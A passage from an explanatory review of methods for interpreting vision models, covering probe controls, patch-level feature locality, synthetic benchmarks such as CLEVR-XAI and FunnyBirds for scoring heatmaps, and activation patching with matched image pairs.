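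These results fit the idea that the component helps to separate objects. However, Li and colleagues compared the shuffled vectors only with intact ones, and shuffling any equally large component might also do damage. They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks.

### What the accuracy figure left out

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) examined what the object-binding probe had learned. Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can get many pairs right by linking nearby patches. If the vectors encoded each object's identity, the probe should link patches of the same object equally well at any distance.

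Singal took pairs of patches from the same object, grouped the objects by size, and measured how the probe's answer changed with distance. In DINOv3, for objects of 32 to 64 patches, the average probability of "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.56 for patches 10 to 15 apart. The other sizes gave almost the same curve. It fits the formula

*P*(same | *d*) = *a*·*e*<sup>−*d*/λ</sup> + *c*,

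where *d* is the distance in patches, *a* is the size of the part that decays, λ is the distance over which that part shrinks to 37% of its value, and *c* is a floor. On COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43. Singal puts little weight on the exact value of λ, which varies with the probe and with how the distances are grouped. Three kinds of probe all showed the decay, but in DINOv3 the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44.

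Singal notes that some decay with distance is unsurprising, because nearby patches tend to look alike. But the decay greatly reduces accuracy on large objects. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects of 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% in objects of 64 or more. Large objects did worse mainly because they contain more distant pairs. Among pairs at the same distance, object size made little difference.

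The probe also wrongly assigned patches from two different objects to one object more often when the objects were of the same class (two chairs, for example, rather than a chair and a table). The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. To see how much of this came from similar appearance, Singal tried a simpler rule that assigns two patches to the same object if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above a threshold. Its gap was only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal concludes that the probe picks up a class signal beyond raw similarity, and connects this signal to the floor *c*. The comparison is suggestive, but lower accuracy could also make the simpler rule's gap smaller, since a classifier that guessed at random would have no gap.

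Li and colleagues' own examples give mixed evidence. In a picture with two identical red cars, DINOv2's middle layers represented the cars as separate objects, but its later layers increasingly represented them as one. In a picture of overlapping deer, the probe linked separate visible regions of the same animal, which is hard to explain by distance alone.

The 90.2% accuracy is still good evidence that the vectors contain information about which patches belong together. It is weaker evidence that they identify individual objects, because a signal that combined closeness with class would also classify most pairs correctly. An average over all pairs can't distinguish these explanations when most same-object pairs are close together, but reporting accuracy separately by distance, size and class can.

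### Matching on size and distance

In photographs, an object's size, the distance between its patches and its class are all correlated, so an apparent effect of one may come from another. Singal handles this by matching. To measure the effect of class without that of distance, for example, the researcher groups pairs with similar distances, computes the same-class gap within each group, and takes a weighted average. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on size.

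The probe also seemed to do 8 to 10 points better on partly hidden objects than on fully visible ones. This advantage disappeared after matching on size, with a difference of 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. Singal's explanation for the original gap is that hidden objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central. This explanation is puzzling because larger objects otherwise scored lower.

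Researchers can only match on properties that the dataset records. ADE20K marks which objects are partly hidden and which parts belong to which object, but COCO does not, so Singal could repeat only the distance and class measurements on COCO. Matching also leaves less data to average. Few objects are large enough to contain patches more than 20 apart, so the averages for those distances are noisy.

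### Base rates and untrained networks

When one answer is much more common than the other, a probe can reach high accuracy by nearly always giving that answer. One remedy is to train on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, as Singal did. Another is to use a score that doesn't depend on a cut-off, such as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that the probe scores a random same-object pair higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. On COCO, Singal measured an AUC of 0.85 for CLIP and 0.54 for MAE, which shows MAE's weakness more clearly than its accuracy of 76.3% does.

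A good score also doesn't show that the network learned anything, because some of the information in the pixels passes through even a network with random weights. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, therefore trained the same probes on a ViT that had learned only to classify images and on a randomly initialised copy.

One probe predicted whether most of a photograph's annotators had marked an object boundary in a given 16-pixel patch. They had in about 32% of patches. Sanghavi scored the probe by average precision (AP). To calculate AP, patches are ranked from the highest probe score to the lowest. For each true boundary patch, the share of boundary patches is calculated among all patches ranked up to and including it, and AP is the average of those shares. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives roughly the base rate of 0.32.

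The trained network reached an AP of 0.833 at layer 5, and the random network reached about 0.60. Chance is 0.32, so slightly more than half of the trained network's improvement over chance required no learning. Comparing it only with chance would overstate how much it had learned about boundaries. Accuracy would also have been misleading. At the input to the first block, the probe on the trained network labelled most patches as boundaries, so it was right only 44.5% of the time, far less than if it had always answered "no boundary". Its AP of 0.456 shows that it still ranked patches better than chance.

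Sanghavi's other probe estimated the average depth of each patch in indoor photographs. At layer 8, it was off by 0.88 metres on average with the trained network and by 1.12 metres with the random one. Position probably helps with the random network, since the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows the nearest part of the floor. The reported depth errors at layers 5 and 8 are identical to four decimal places, so the data hardly support Sanghavi's conclusion that boundaries become readable two or three layers before depth.

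Random directions provide a similar control for ablations. If *ŵ* is the depth probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ* removes that direction from a patch's vector *h*. When Sanghavi did this at layer 8, the probe's error rose from 0.88 to 1.60 metres, while removing random directions left it almost unchanged. The increase therefore depended on the direction removed. Li and colleagues' shuffling experiment lacks such a comparison. A probe is bound to fail without the one direction it uses, so Sanghavi's result doesn't show that the ViT uses depth to classify images.

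### Does a patch's vector describe that patch?

Comparing a feature with patch labels makes sense only if the vector at each position mainly describes the image patch at that position. This is true at the input but may not be true after several attention layers.

Much of the information does stay in place. One way to see this is the logit lens, which applies a network's output layer to vectors from earlier layers. Joseph's map of the cat in the toilet came from treating each patch this way. The method also works for vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. A VLM feeds the patch vectors into a language model, whose output layer gives a score to every word piece in its vocabulary. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of word *v<sub>j</sub>* for a patch vector *h* as

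*p*(*v<sub>j</sub>* | *h*) = exp((*Uh*)<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp((*Uh*)<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *U* is the matrix of the output layer. The most probable word serves as the patch's label.

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), which credits Joseph for the idea, used these words to draw segmentation maps for the VLM LLaVA-1.5. For a picture of a bear, the map marks every patch whose word is "bear", "head", "eye", "nose" or "paw". In LLaVA, *Encoded but Unused* (2026) sampled five patches from each labelled object. The patches on a plate gave no useful words until the middle layers, where they gave "plate", "white" and "round". For a hat and a bowl, the object's name came first in the earliest layers. A researcher who tested only one layer could wrongly conclude that the model had missed the plate. However, these are a few illustrative pictures, and the word lists are generous, since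 a patch on the bear's ear counts as correct if its word is "paw".

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested how well features track location, across whole SAEs for three CLIP models. They cut two overlapping crops from an image, one patch apart, so that nearly all patches appeared in both crops with identical pixels, and measured how far each feature's activity moved relative to the picture. Between 68% and 85% of the features stayed roughly in place, depending on the model, while the rest shifted unpredictably. The stable features matter most for locating things. In the smallest model, removing them cut the average IoU of a segmentation probe on ADE20K from 25.9% to 11.7%, while removing the unstable ones left it almost unchanged at 26.0%. The unstable features respond mainly to a few patches with unusually large vectors, which often lie in plain background.

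A stable feature can still depend on other patches. Moving the crop moves the whole scene together, so a feature that is active on a bird's wing because of the bird's head would stay on the wing and pass this test.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the input and found features that respond to something outside the patch where they are most active. In one picture, a feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of floor, but the tracing method attributed the activation to spilled pills elsewhere. The feature responded only when pills appeared together with a frowning face. A test against patch labels would give the feature some credit for "floor" and none for "pills".

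The team reviewed the first 100 features at each layer of a CLIP model by hand. Before layer 9, only features tied to the CLS token had displaced activity. At layer 22, about 14% of features were displaced. To check the tracing method, the team added patches to a blank image in order of importance. The patches that the method picked out restored a feature's activity better than the patches where the feature had been most active. The 14% figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, but Ro and colleagues also report that displaced features are a minority.

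### Information from other parts of an object

The problem is worse for parts of an object than these counts suggest. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict details of birds and faces, such as wing colour or whether a person is smiling. Each probe took as input the average vector over the patches of one part. The team then compared the probe for the part that has the detail with the probes for other parts. If each vector held information only about its own patch, wing patches should predict wing colour much better than head patches do.

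With DINOv3, the right part had an advantage of only 0.019 in average precision for birds and 0.036 for faces. Parts of an animal tend to match, so a head may be a real clue to the wing. To control for this, the team reran the model with attention between parts blocked, so that each part's vectors held no information from the others. The right part's advantage rose to 0.070 for birds and 0.266 for faces. The difference is due to mixing, and it appeared in all seven models where the team could make this comparison. A probe that detects "smiling" from the patches over someone's eyes may therefore be correct about the face without showing that those patches depict a smile. The same mixing may help the object-binding probe, since patches that have exchanged information about an object are easier to recognise as belonging together.

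In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested classifiers that explain their answers by listing evidence from parts. Such a classifier might report that it recognised a species mostly by its wing. They replaced the wing's pixels with the average colour and checked how much evidence the classifier still credited to the wing. In their illustrated examples, existing models kept 75–95% of a part's evidence after its pixels were removed. Across 200 bird photographs and three ways of removing pixels, the five part-based classifiers they tested kept 62–108%. A classifier that encodes groups of patches separately kept only 12–20%.

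They also gave the classifiers each part alone, without any other patches. PDiscoFormer's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 55.9%, and ProtoViT's fell from 82.5% to 0.7%. Some of the loss came from the unfamiliar input, because retraining the last blocks on isolated parts brought PDiscoFormer back to 85.1%, though ProtoViT recovered only to 15.4%. These classifiers add their own components to a ViT, so the percentages don't carry over to SAE features or simple probes. But the evidence leaks through attention between patches, which ordinary ViTs also have. When the team allowed full attention in their own classifier, it kept 81–95% of the evidence for missing parts, compared with 6–19% when each part was isolated.

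A researcher with segmentation masks can run a similar check on any feature that seems to match a label. If a feature is active on wing patches, the researcher can use the mask to cover the wing's pixels. If the feature stays active, at least some of its information comes from elsewhere. The result can depend on how the pixels are covered. PDiscoFormer kept 66% of a part's evidence when Tomczyk and colleagues covered the part with the average colour, but 108% when they blurred it. A blurred wing still has some of the wing's colour and shape, while a flat patch of colour probably never appeared on a bird in the network's training images.

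## Synthetic scenes that mark which objects matter

Researchers often score heatmaps by how well they match a segmentation mask. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-S masks to compare 13 heatmap methods on eight networks. But a network may recognise a ship partly by the water around it, and a heatmap that correctly highlights the water would score lower. A program that draws scenes can avoid much of this problem by giving every picture the same empty background and recording which objects determine the answer to a question.

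### How CLEVR generates scenes and questions

Much of this work builds on CLEVR, the dataset that Joseph feared would be too hard for CLIP. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built it to test whether models reason about pictures or exploit biases in the questions. They named it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. The dataset has 100,000 images and nearly a million questions.

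For each image, the generator chooses three to ten objects at random. Every object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, rubber or metal, and one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds. The generator places them on a flat surface so that none intersect and all are at least partly visible. It stores the result as a scene graph, which lists each object's attributes and which other objects are to its left, to its right, in front of it and behind it. These relations are geometric; for instance, "behind" means further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground. The 3D program Blender then draws the picture, with small random shifts in the lights and camera.

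A question in CLEVR is a small program that runs on the scene graph. Take the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" and a scene with a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube at the front. The program has seven steps:

1. `scene` returns all three objects.
2. `filter_shape` keeps the cylinder.
3. `unique` checks that exactly one object is left and passes it on.
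4. `relate` finds everything behind the cylinder, which is the large cube.
5. `filter_shape` keeps the cubes in that set, which is again the large cube.
6. `unique` checks that there is only one.
7. `query_color` returns "brown".

The generator therefore has both the answer and the objects selected at each step. If the scene had two cylinders, step 3 would fail and the generator would discard the question. It also avoids questions with unnecessary parts. If the scene had only one cube, the question would not need to mention the cylinder to identify it.

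Finally, the generator balances the answers so that a model can't do well by always guessing the most common one. This worked for questions about colour, shape, size and material, where a model that saw only the questions did no better than chance. But the same model got 42% of the counting questions right and 60% of the questions about whether something exists. Johnson and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions more often match no object, so the length of a question hints at the answer.

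Stanford University's *CLEVR* page offers the generator's code, so other researchers can render new scenes and change what the program records.

### Turning objects into masks

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used the CLEVR generator to build a test for heatmaps in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. CLEVR records where each object is but not which pixels it covers, so they rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and each object in its own flat colour, which gave the exact outline of each object. The test has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones.

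A simple question is about one attribute of one object, such as the material of the tiny cyan sphere. One mask for the question contains that object's pixels. A second mask contains every object in the scene and is a weaker check, testing only whether a heatmap avoids the empty background.

The team made four masks for complex questions, which involve several objects. One asks whether anything else is the same size as the shiny sphere. The program selects the metal objects, then the spheres among them, checks that there is only one, finds the other objects of that size and tests whether there are any.

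| Mask | Which objects it contains | In the example | Average share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Those that a `unique` step returns | The small metal sphere | 5.1% |
| Unique first-non-empty | The same, plus the last non-empty set in the program | Also the three other small objects | 6.4% |
| Union | Those that any step after `scene` returns | Also a large metal cylinder | 12.0% |
| All objects | Everything in the scene | Everything | 16.2% |

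None of these masks is the only correct one, because each assumes a particular way of working out the answer. A natural test is to remove an object and see whether the right answer changes. Removing any one of the three other small objects leaves the answer as "yes", so by this test none of them matters individually. Removing all three changes the answer to "no", so together they do matter. Without the sphere, the question no longer makes sense. Removing the large cylinder doesn't change the answer, but someone who works through the program step by step has to look at it to rule it out.

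Some questions lack certain masks. For example, a question about objects in either of two groups may never single out one object, so it has no Unique mask. The *CLEVR-XAI* repository lists Unique masks for 89,873 of the 100,000 complex questions. When the correct answer is that no such object exists, it is unclear what a heatmap should highlight. Arras and colleagues left those questions out of their comparison, along with counting questions, which their network answered less reliably.

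### Scoring a heatmap

Let *R<sub>p</sub>* be the heatmap's score for pixel *p*, which researchers call the pixel's relevance, and let *G* be the set of *K* pixels in the mask. Arras and colleagues proposed two measures:

- **Relevance mass accuracy** is the share of all relevance that falls inside the mask, Σ<sub>*p*∈*G*</sub> *R<sub>p</sub>* / Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *R<sub>p</sub>*.
- **Relevance rank accuracy** is the share of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask.

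Suppose a picture has 16 pixels and the object covers four of them. The heatmap gives those four pixels scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0. It gives two background pixels scores of 4 and 2, and the other ten get 0. The scores inside the object's mask add up to 10, out of a total of 16 for the whole picture, so the mass accuracy is 0.625. The four highest scores are 6, 4, 3 and 2, and two of them are inside the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

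If the background pixel with a score of 4 scored 40 instead, mass accuracy would drop to 10/52, or 0.19, while rank accuracy would stay at 0.5. This is because mass accuracy is sensitive to a few extreme scores, while rank accuracy depends only on which pixels score highest. Neither metric requires the heatmap to match the object's outline the way IoU does. A heatmap with all its relevance on one pixel of the object has a mass accuracy of 1, which is reasonable because a model may need only part of an object.

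A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score has a mass accuracy equal to the mask's share of the image, which is 4/16, or 0.25, in the toy picture. Arras and colleagues gave their network images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the target of a simple question covered 428 of those pixels on average, so a uniform heatmap would score 0.026. A score of 0.25 would therefore be no better than uniform in the toy picture but almost ten times the uniform score in CLEVR-XAI.

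The scores also depend on how researchers prepare the heatmap. Most methods give each pixel three values, one per colour channel, and some may be negative. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways to combine them into one non-negative number. The best ways for mass accuracy involved squaring the values, which shifts relevance towards the peaks. In the toy picture, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 0.625 to 46/66, or 0.70, without changing the order of the pixels.

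### Comparing ten methods on one network

Arras and colleagues tested ten methods on a Relation Network, a small model designed for questions of this type. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and the model processes every pair of these vectors together with the question. The model answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the team scored heatmaps only for correct answers.

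The table shows the average mass accuracy of several methods on simple questions. The last column divides the first score by the second to estimate what share of the relevance on objects fell on the right one.

| Method | Target object | All objects | Target's share of relevance on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 73% |
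| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.72 | 81% |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 28% |
| Uniform heatmap | 0.03 | 0.16 | 16% |

LRP starts from the score of the model's answer and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. The best version counted only positive contributions. Leaving aside constant terms, an input with activation *z<sub>i</sub>* and weights *w<sub>ij</sub>* receives

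*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [(*z<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>*)<sup>+</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*z<sub>k</sub>w<sub>kj</sub>*)<sup>+</sup>] *R<sub>j</sub>*,

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

Integrated Gradients assigned as little relevance to the background as LRP did, but more to the wrong objects. Guided Backprop assigned more relevance to the background, but most of the relevance it assigned to objects was on the right one. A test with one object per picture couldn't have distinguished these two kinds of error.

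Grad-CAM did badly partly because its maps are coarse. It combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and stretches the result to the size of the image. In this network that layer is a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers about 330 pixels, while the average small object covers 189. Even a map with a single active cell in the right place would extend past the edges of such an object. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's score rose to 0.29. Researchers can therefore infer little from its low score about how it would do on a network with a finer grid.

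Integrated Gradients depends heavily on a choice that the user has to make. The method compares the image *x* with a baseline image *x*′ that should contain no information, and gives each input value the relevance

*R<sub>i</sub>* = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x<sub>i</sub>* dα,

where *f* is the score of the model's answer. The integral measures how strongly that score responds to the value *x<sub>i</sub>* as the baseline gradually turns into the image. With a baseline in the average colour of CLEVR's pictures, the mass accuracy was 0.71. With a black baseline, which the method's inventors had used, it was 0.27.

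This is probably because CLEVR's background is grey, like the average colour used as the baseline. The first factor in the formula is therefore close to zero for background pixels, and they get almost no relevance whatever the network does. With a black baseline, they can get a lot. The grey baseline thus gives the method information about which part of a CLEVR scene is empty, which no single colour could do for a photograph of a street.

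Arras and colleagues used the simple questions both to choose the best version of each method and to report its score. They acknowledged this and noted that users normally have no such score to tune against. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Integrated Gradients' scores with two different baselines differ by 0.44, about three times the 0.14 gap between the method and LRP. The table therefore shows how well each method can do on CLEVR with the right settings, which may be much better than the results a user would get.

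Wojciech Samek, one of the team, also co-developed LRP. He said in a news item from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, that they were "extremely happy" that it was among the best methods. The masks and measures are public, so others can check the result, but the team had to choose the network, the measures and the range of versions to try. An independent comparison with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

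The results also contradict those of an earlier test of whether randomising a network's weights changes its heatmaps, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed. Arras and colleagues argue that randomising the weights takes the test too far from the model people want to explain. But the two tests also measure different things, since a heatmap can respond to the weights and still be too blurry to pick out a small sphere.

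### When the model looks elsewhere

All of these scores assume that the model uses the objects in the mask. But the mask only marks which objects matter for the task. If a network reaches the answer another way, a heatmap that correctly shows this would get a low score.

In the CLEVR scene with the two brown cubes, for example, a model can ignore the cylinder and answer "brown" because every cube is brown. A correct heatmap for this model might divide its relevance equally between the cubes. The Unique mask contains only the cylinder and the large cube, so the half on the other cube would count as an error.

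Johnson and colleagues measured how common such cases are by cutting steps from each program until the answer changed. They call the shortest version that still gives the right answer the "effective question". In the example, it is "What color is the cube?" For the models of 2016, accuracy on questions about attributes fell as the effective question got longer but was unrelated to the length of the full question. This suggests that the models often skipped steps. The models also used position as a shortcut. If the only purple cube in a scene is in the front half of the picture, a model can find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" without looking for the sphere. The best model did significantly worse on attribute questions when the team excluded cases like this.

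Arras and colleagues tried to answer the objection with questions about colour. A model can perhaps infer an object's shape from its shadow, but it can find the colour only on the object itself. If the network often relied on other parts of the image for other attributes, heatmaps should match the mask much better for colour questions than for simple questions in general. The difference was small, with LRP scoring 0.87 on colour questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, and Integrated Gradients scoring 0.70 and 0.71. The team concluded that the network relies mainly on the target object whatever the question.

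This is some support for the masks, but it assumes that the heatmaps correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, which is what the masks are supposed to test. A method that always highlighted the object named in the question, regardless of how the network used it, would also get similar scores for every attribute. The argument also doesn't cover complex questions, where the network can most easily skip steps. Even for a colour question, the network has to identify the right object. To find "the large ball" it may compare several balls, and relevance on the others would then be correct.

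The problem is clearer when the network is wrong. In one scene it misclassified a yellow rubber ball as brown, and the heatmaps highlighted a small brown cylinder nearby. The answer probably came from that cylinder, yet every method scored 0, so the team excluded wrong answers. A network can also use the wrong object and be right by luck, since any two objects have a 50% chance of being the same size. With 98.2% of answers correct, this can't happen often on the simple questions.

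Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction. They want heatmaps to match the features that influence the prediction, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation. Researchers can plant a known shortcut in the training data, as the dataset CLEVR-Hans does, or find these features by changing the picture and observing the model's output.

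### Removing parts from a bird

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) presents a dataset of 50 species of cartoon-like birds, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Every bird has the same body and five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet and 9 tails make 2,592 combinations, and each species is one of them.

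To measure how much a part *S<sub>j</sub>* matters, the program renders the same bird without it, and the researcher computes

*g<sub>j</sub>* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S<sub>j</sub>*),

where *f* is the model's score for the species. If the score drops by 4 without the beak and by 1 without the eyes, the beak mattered more to this model.

Removing something from a photograph leaves a hole, and Tomczyk and colleagues found that the result can depend on how the researcher fills it. FunnyBirds avoids this problem by rendering whatever is behind the missing part and by including birds with missing parts in the training images, so such birds are not new to the network. If several species share all the remaining parts, the training label divides the probability equally among them.

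To score a heatmap, Hesse and colleagues add up its relevance within each part, rank the parts by these sums, and compare that ranking with the ranking by *g<sub>j</sub>*. The heatmap's score is ½ + ρ/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over the test images. Suppose the model's score drops most when the beak is removed, followed by the wings, tail, eyes and feet. If the heatmap swaps the beak and the wings but ranks the rest correctly, ρ is 0.9 and the heatmap's score is 0.95. A random order would score 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.6 is poor.

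Other tests check whether the parts that a heatmap marks as important are enough to keep the prediction the same, and whether the heatmap changes in the right way when it is generated for a different species. Hesse and colleagues averaged the test results for each of 24 combinations of method and network. Grad-CAM, the worst method on CLEVR-XAI, had one of the best scores on the convolutional network VGG16, at 0.86. It scored 0.69 on ResNet-50, another convolutional network, and 0.66 on a ViT. Integrated Gradients was more consistent, scoring 0.85, 0.81 and 0.82 on the same three networks. A ranking from one network and one dataset is weak evidence about a method in general. All the methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

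FunnyBirds comes closer to measuring what the model uses, but it measures only how the output depends on each part, not how the network combines the parts. Removing parts one at a time can also miss the importance of parts that substitute for each other. If a model recognises a species by either its wings or its tail, removing one changes little, so both seem unimportant, even though removing both would ruin the prediction. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores treat each part as if the model processed it separately.

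Backups of this kind should be common in FunnyBirds, because the 50 species use so few of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts. If the species are chosen at random, there is about a 14% chance that a bird without its tail could belong to another species, and about a 4% chance for a bird without its eyes. Otherwise, the remaining parts still identify the species, and training rewards the network for giving the same answer. The test then relies on changes in the score that often don't change the answer.

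Some heatmap methods also work by removing regions and measuring the change in the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the FunnyBirds approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They use the same formula to define a feature's true importance and to describe how such methods estimate it. A method that removed exactly the five bird parts would get a perfect ranking by construction. For other methods, the score measures how well they predict the result of a removal experiment. This is useful because researchers can't run clean removal experiments on most photographs.

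### Shapes on cluttered backgrounds

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures designed so that the network can classify them only by the shape they contain. Each picture shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position vary at random. All six classes use the same backgrounds, and the test backgrounds don't appear in training.

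The networks in the study classified about 99% of the test pictures correctly. A network that looked only at the background could get no more than one in six right, so Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the shape. They use the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap. This argument is simpler than the one for CLEVR-XAI and doesn't depend on any heatmap. High accuracy on CLEVR wouldn't be enough to show which objects a network relies on, because other objects in a scene can also reveal the answer.

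However, 99% accuracy doesn't show which parts of the shape a network uses. Three corners may be enough to recognise a triangle. A network may distinguish an empty circle from a filled one using the pixels inside the outline, which are only background in an empty circle.

This matters because the team scores heatmaps by treating the heatmap *L* and the mask *G* as long lists of numbers and computing their cosine similarity, *L*·*G* / (‖*L*‖‖*G*‖). If a network uses only a quarter of the shape's pixels, a perfect heatmap that highlights exactly those pixels equally has a similarity of √(1/4), or 0.5. Its mass accuracy would be 1. Cosine similarity is thus stricter than the evidence from accuracy justifies.

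The team mainly used the dataset to check the measures researchers rely on for photographs, which need no ground truth. One of these, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the heatmap and records how much confidence the model loses. A heatmap that scores every pixel 1 leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. The team also tried a map that is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. This map only dims the picture, but on ImageNet photographs it scored about as well as real heatmaps.

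Across ten heatmap methods and four networks, Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the ground-truth scores, both on the shapes and on FunnyBirds. ROAD had a much stronger correlation. It replaces pixels in order of importance and compares the effect of starting with the most important ones with that of starting with the least important. The team's measure, ARCC, combines ROAD with two other measures. It had the strongest correlation on the shapes but was no better than ROAD alone on FunnyBirds. FunnyBirds is the fairer test of ARCC because the team designed both ARCC and the shapes.

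### Comparing heatmaps with an edge filter

A heatmap can score well on a synthetic scene just by finding the object, even if the heatmap doesn't depend on the model. To test this, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) compared sixteen heatmap methods with four baselines that don't use the model: the Sobel and Laplace edge filters, random noise, and the image itself. The test images were grey and measured 64 by 64 pixels.

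The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, like pieces from Tetris, on backgrounds of random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. In the simplest task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The mask covers both places in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. In another task, the block can be anywhere and at any of four angles. In a third, every image contains both blocks. They are both brighter or both darker than the background in one class, while in the other class one is brighter and one is darker.

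No method was best throughout. The Laplace filter beat nearly all sixteen methods when the blocks could move and the background was smoothed noise, even though the convolutional network classified every test image correctly. It also beat nearly all of them in the task with two blocks on the same background. An edge filter can't explain a network's decision, so a similar score on these images doesn't show that a heatmap method can.

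The comparison is harsh in one respect, because smoothed noise has few sharp edges and an edge filter can therefore detect a block easily. In a cluttered photograph, the filter would also highlight much of the background. Clark and colleagues also warn that they had to make the movable blocks unusually conspicuous so that all the networks could learn the task.

Their definition of an error is also debatable. They count a pixel as important only if it has a statistical link with the class, but networks can benefit from pixels that have none. Suppose one pixel's value is *s* + *n*, where *s* is the signal that determines the class and *n* is noise, and a background pixel's value is just *n*. The background pixel alone carries no information about the class, but a network can subtract it from the first pixel to recover *s* exactly. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. In a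 photograph, part of the background might reveal the lighting and help a network estimate an object's true colour.

Smoothing the noise creates suppressors, because neighbouring pixels then share some of the noise. In most cases the methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on plain noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the methods assigning relevance to suppressors, which they count as false. That is the right way to count if the goal is to find which pixels are related to, say, a disease. But a heatmap meant to show what the network uses should include a background pixel that acts as a suppressor, since changing it changes the output. Removing parts, as FunnyBirds does, would mark that pixel as important.

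Arras and colleagues didn't include an edge filter in their comparison, but CLEVR-XAI can help researchers detect one. An edge filter gives the same heatmap for every question about a picture, even though the target changes with the question. If it spread its relevance evenly over all the objects and put none on the background, it would score 1 on the all-objects mask but only about 0.16 on the target. To test a new method, a researcher can ask two questions with different targets about the same scene and check whether the relevance moves from one object to the other, without knowing anything about the network.

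## Testing a proposed mechanism with matched image pairs

A correct heatmap and an accurate probe can each be consistent with several ways of reaching an answer. Suppose a model sees a red circle next to a blue circle and correctly answers that they are different. It may compare the colours and then the shapes, or it may compare the objects as wholes without treating colour separately. Both procedures give the right answer for every picture, so we can't tell which one the model uses by collecting more correct answers.

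A researcher can distinguish the procedures by changing activations inside the network and checking whether the answer changes as each one predicts. This works best with a matched pair, two images that differ in one controlled way. A program that draws scenes can change one circle from blue to red and redraw the picture with everything else the same. Any difference between the network's activations on the two pictures then comes from the colour change. Two photographs of different circles would usually also differ in lighting, angle and background.

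### Copying activations between runs

The basic experiment is activation patching, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes as forcing part of a model to take the values it would have had for another input. (The name has nothing to do with image patches.) With a picture of a blue banana and one of a yellow banana, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the yellow banana, the source, and store some of its activations, such as the output of one attention head.
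2. Run the model on the blue banana, the base, and record the answer.
3. Run the base again, but overwrite the chosen activations with the stored ones and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Repeat this for many pairs and count how often the answer flips.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used pairs like this to test nine VLMs, with 100 samples each. Copying only the activations at the text positions flipped 0 to 2% of answers. Copying only the activations at the image positions had nearly the same effect as copying both in the LLaVA models, but only 70% of that effect in Qwen2-VL. Since a flip rate doesn't reflect changes too small to alter the answer, many researchers also measure how much the score for "yellow" rises relative to that for "blue".

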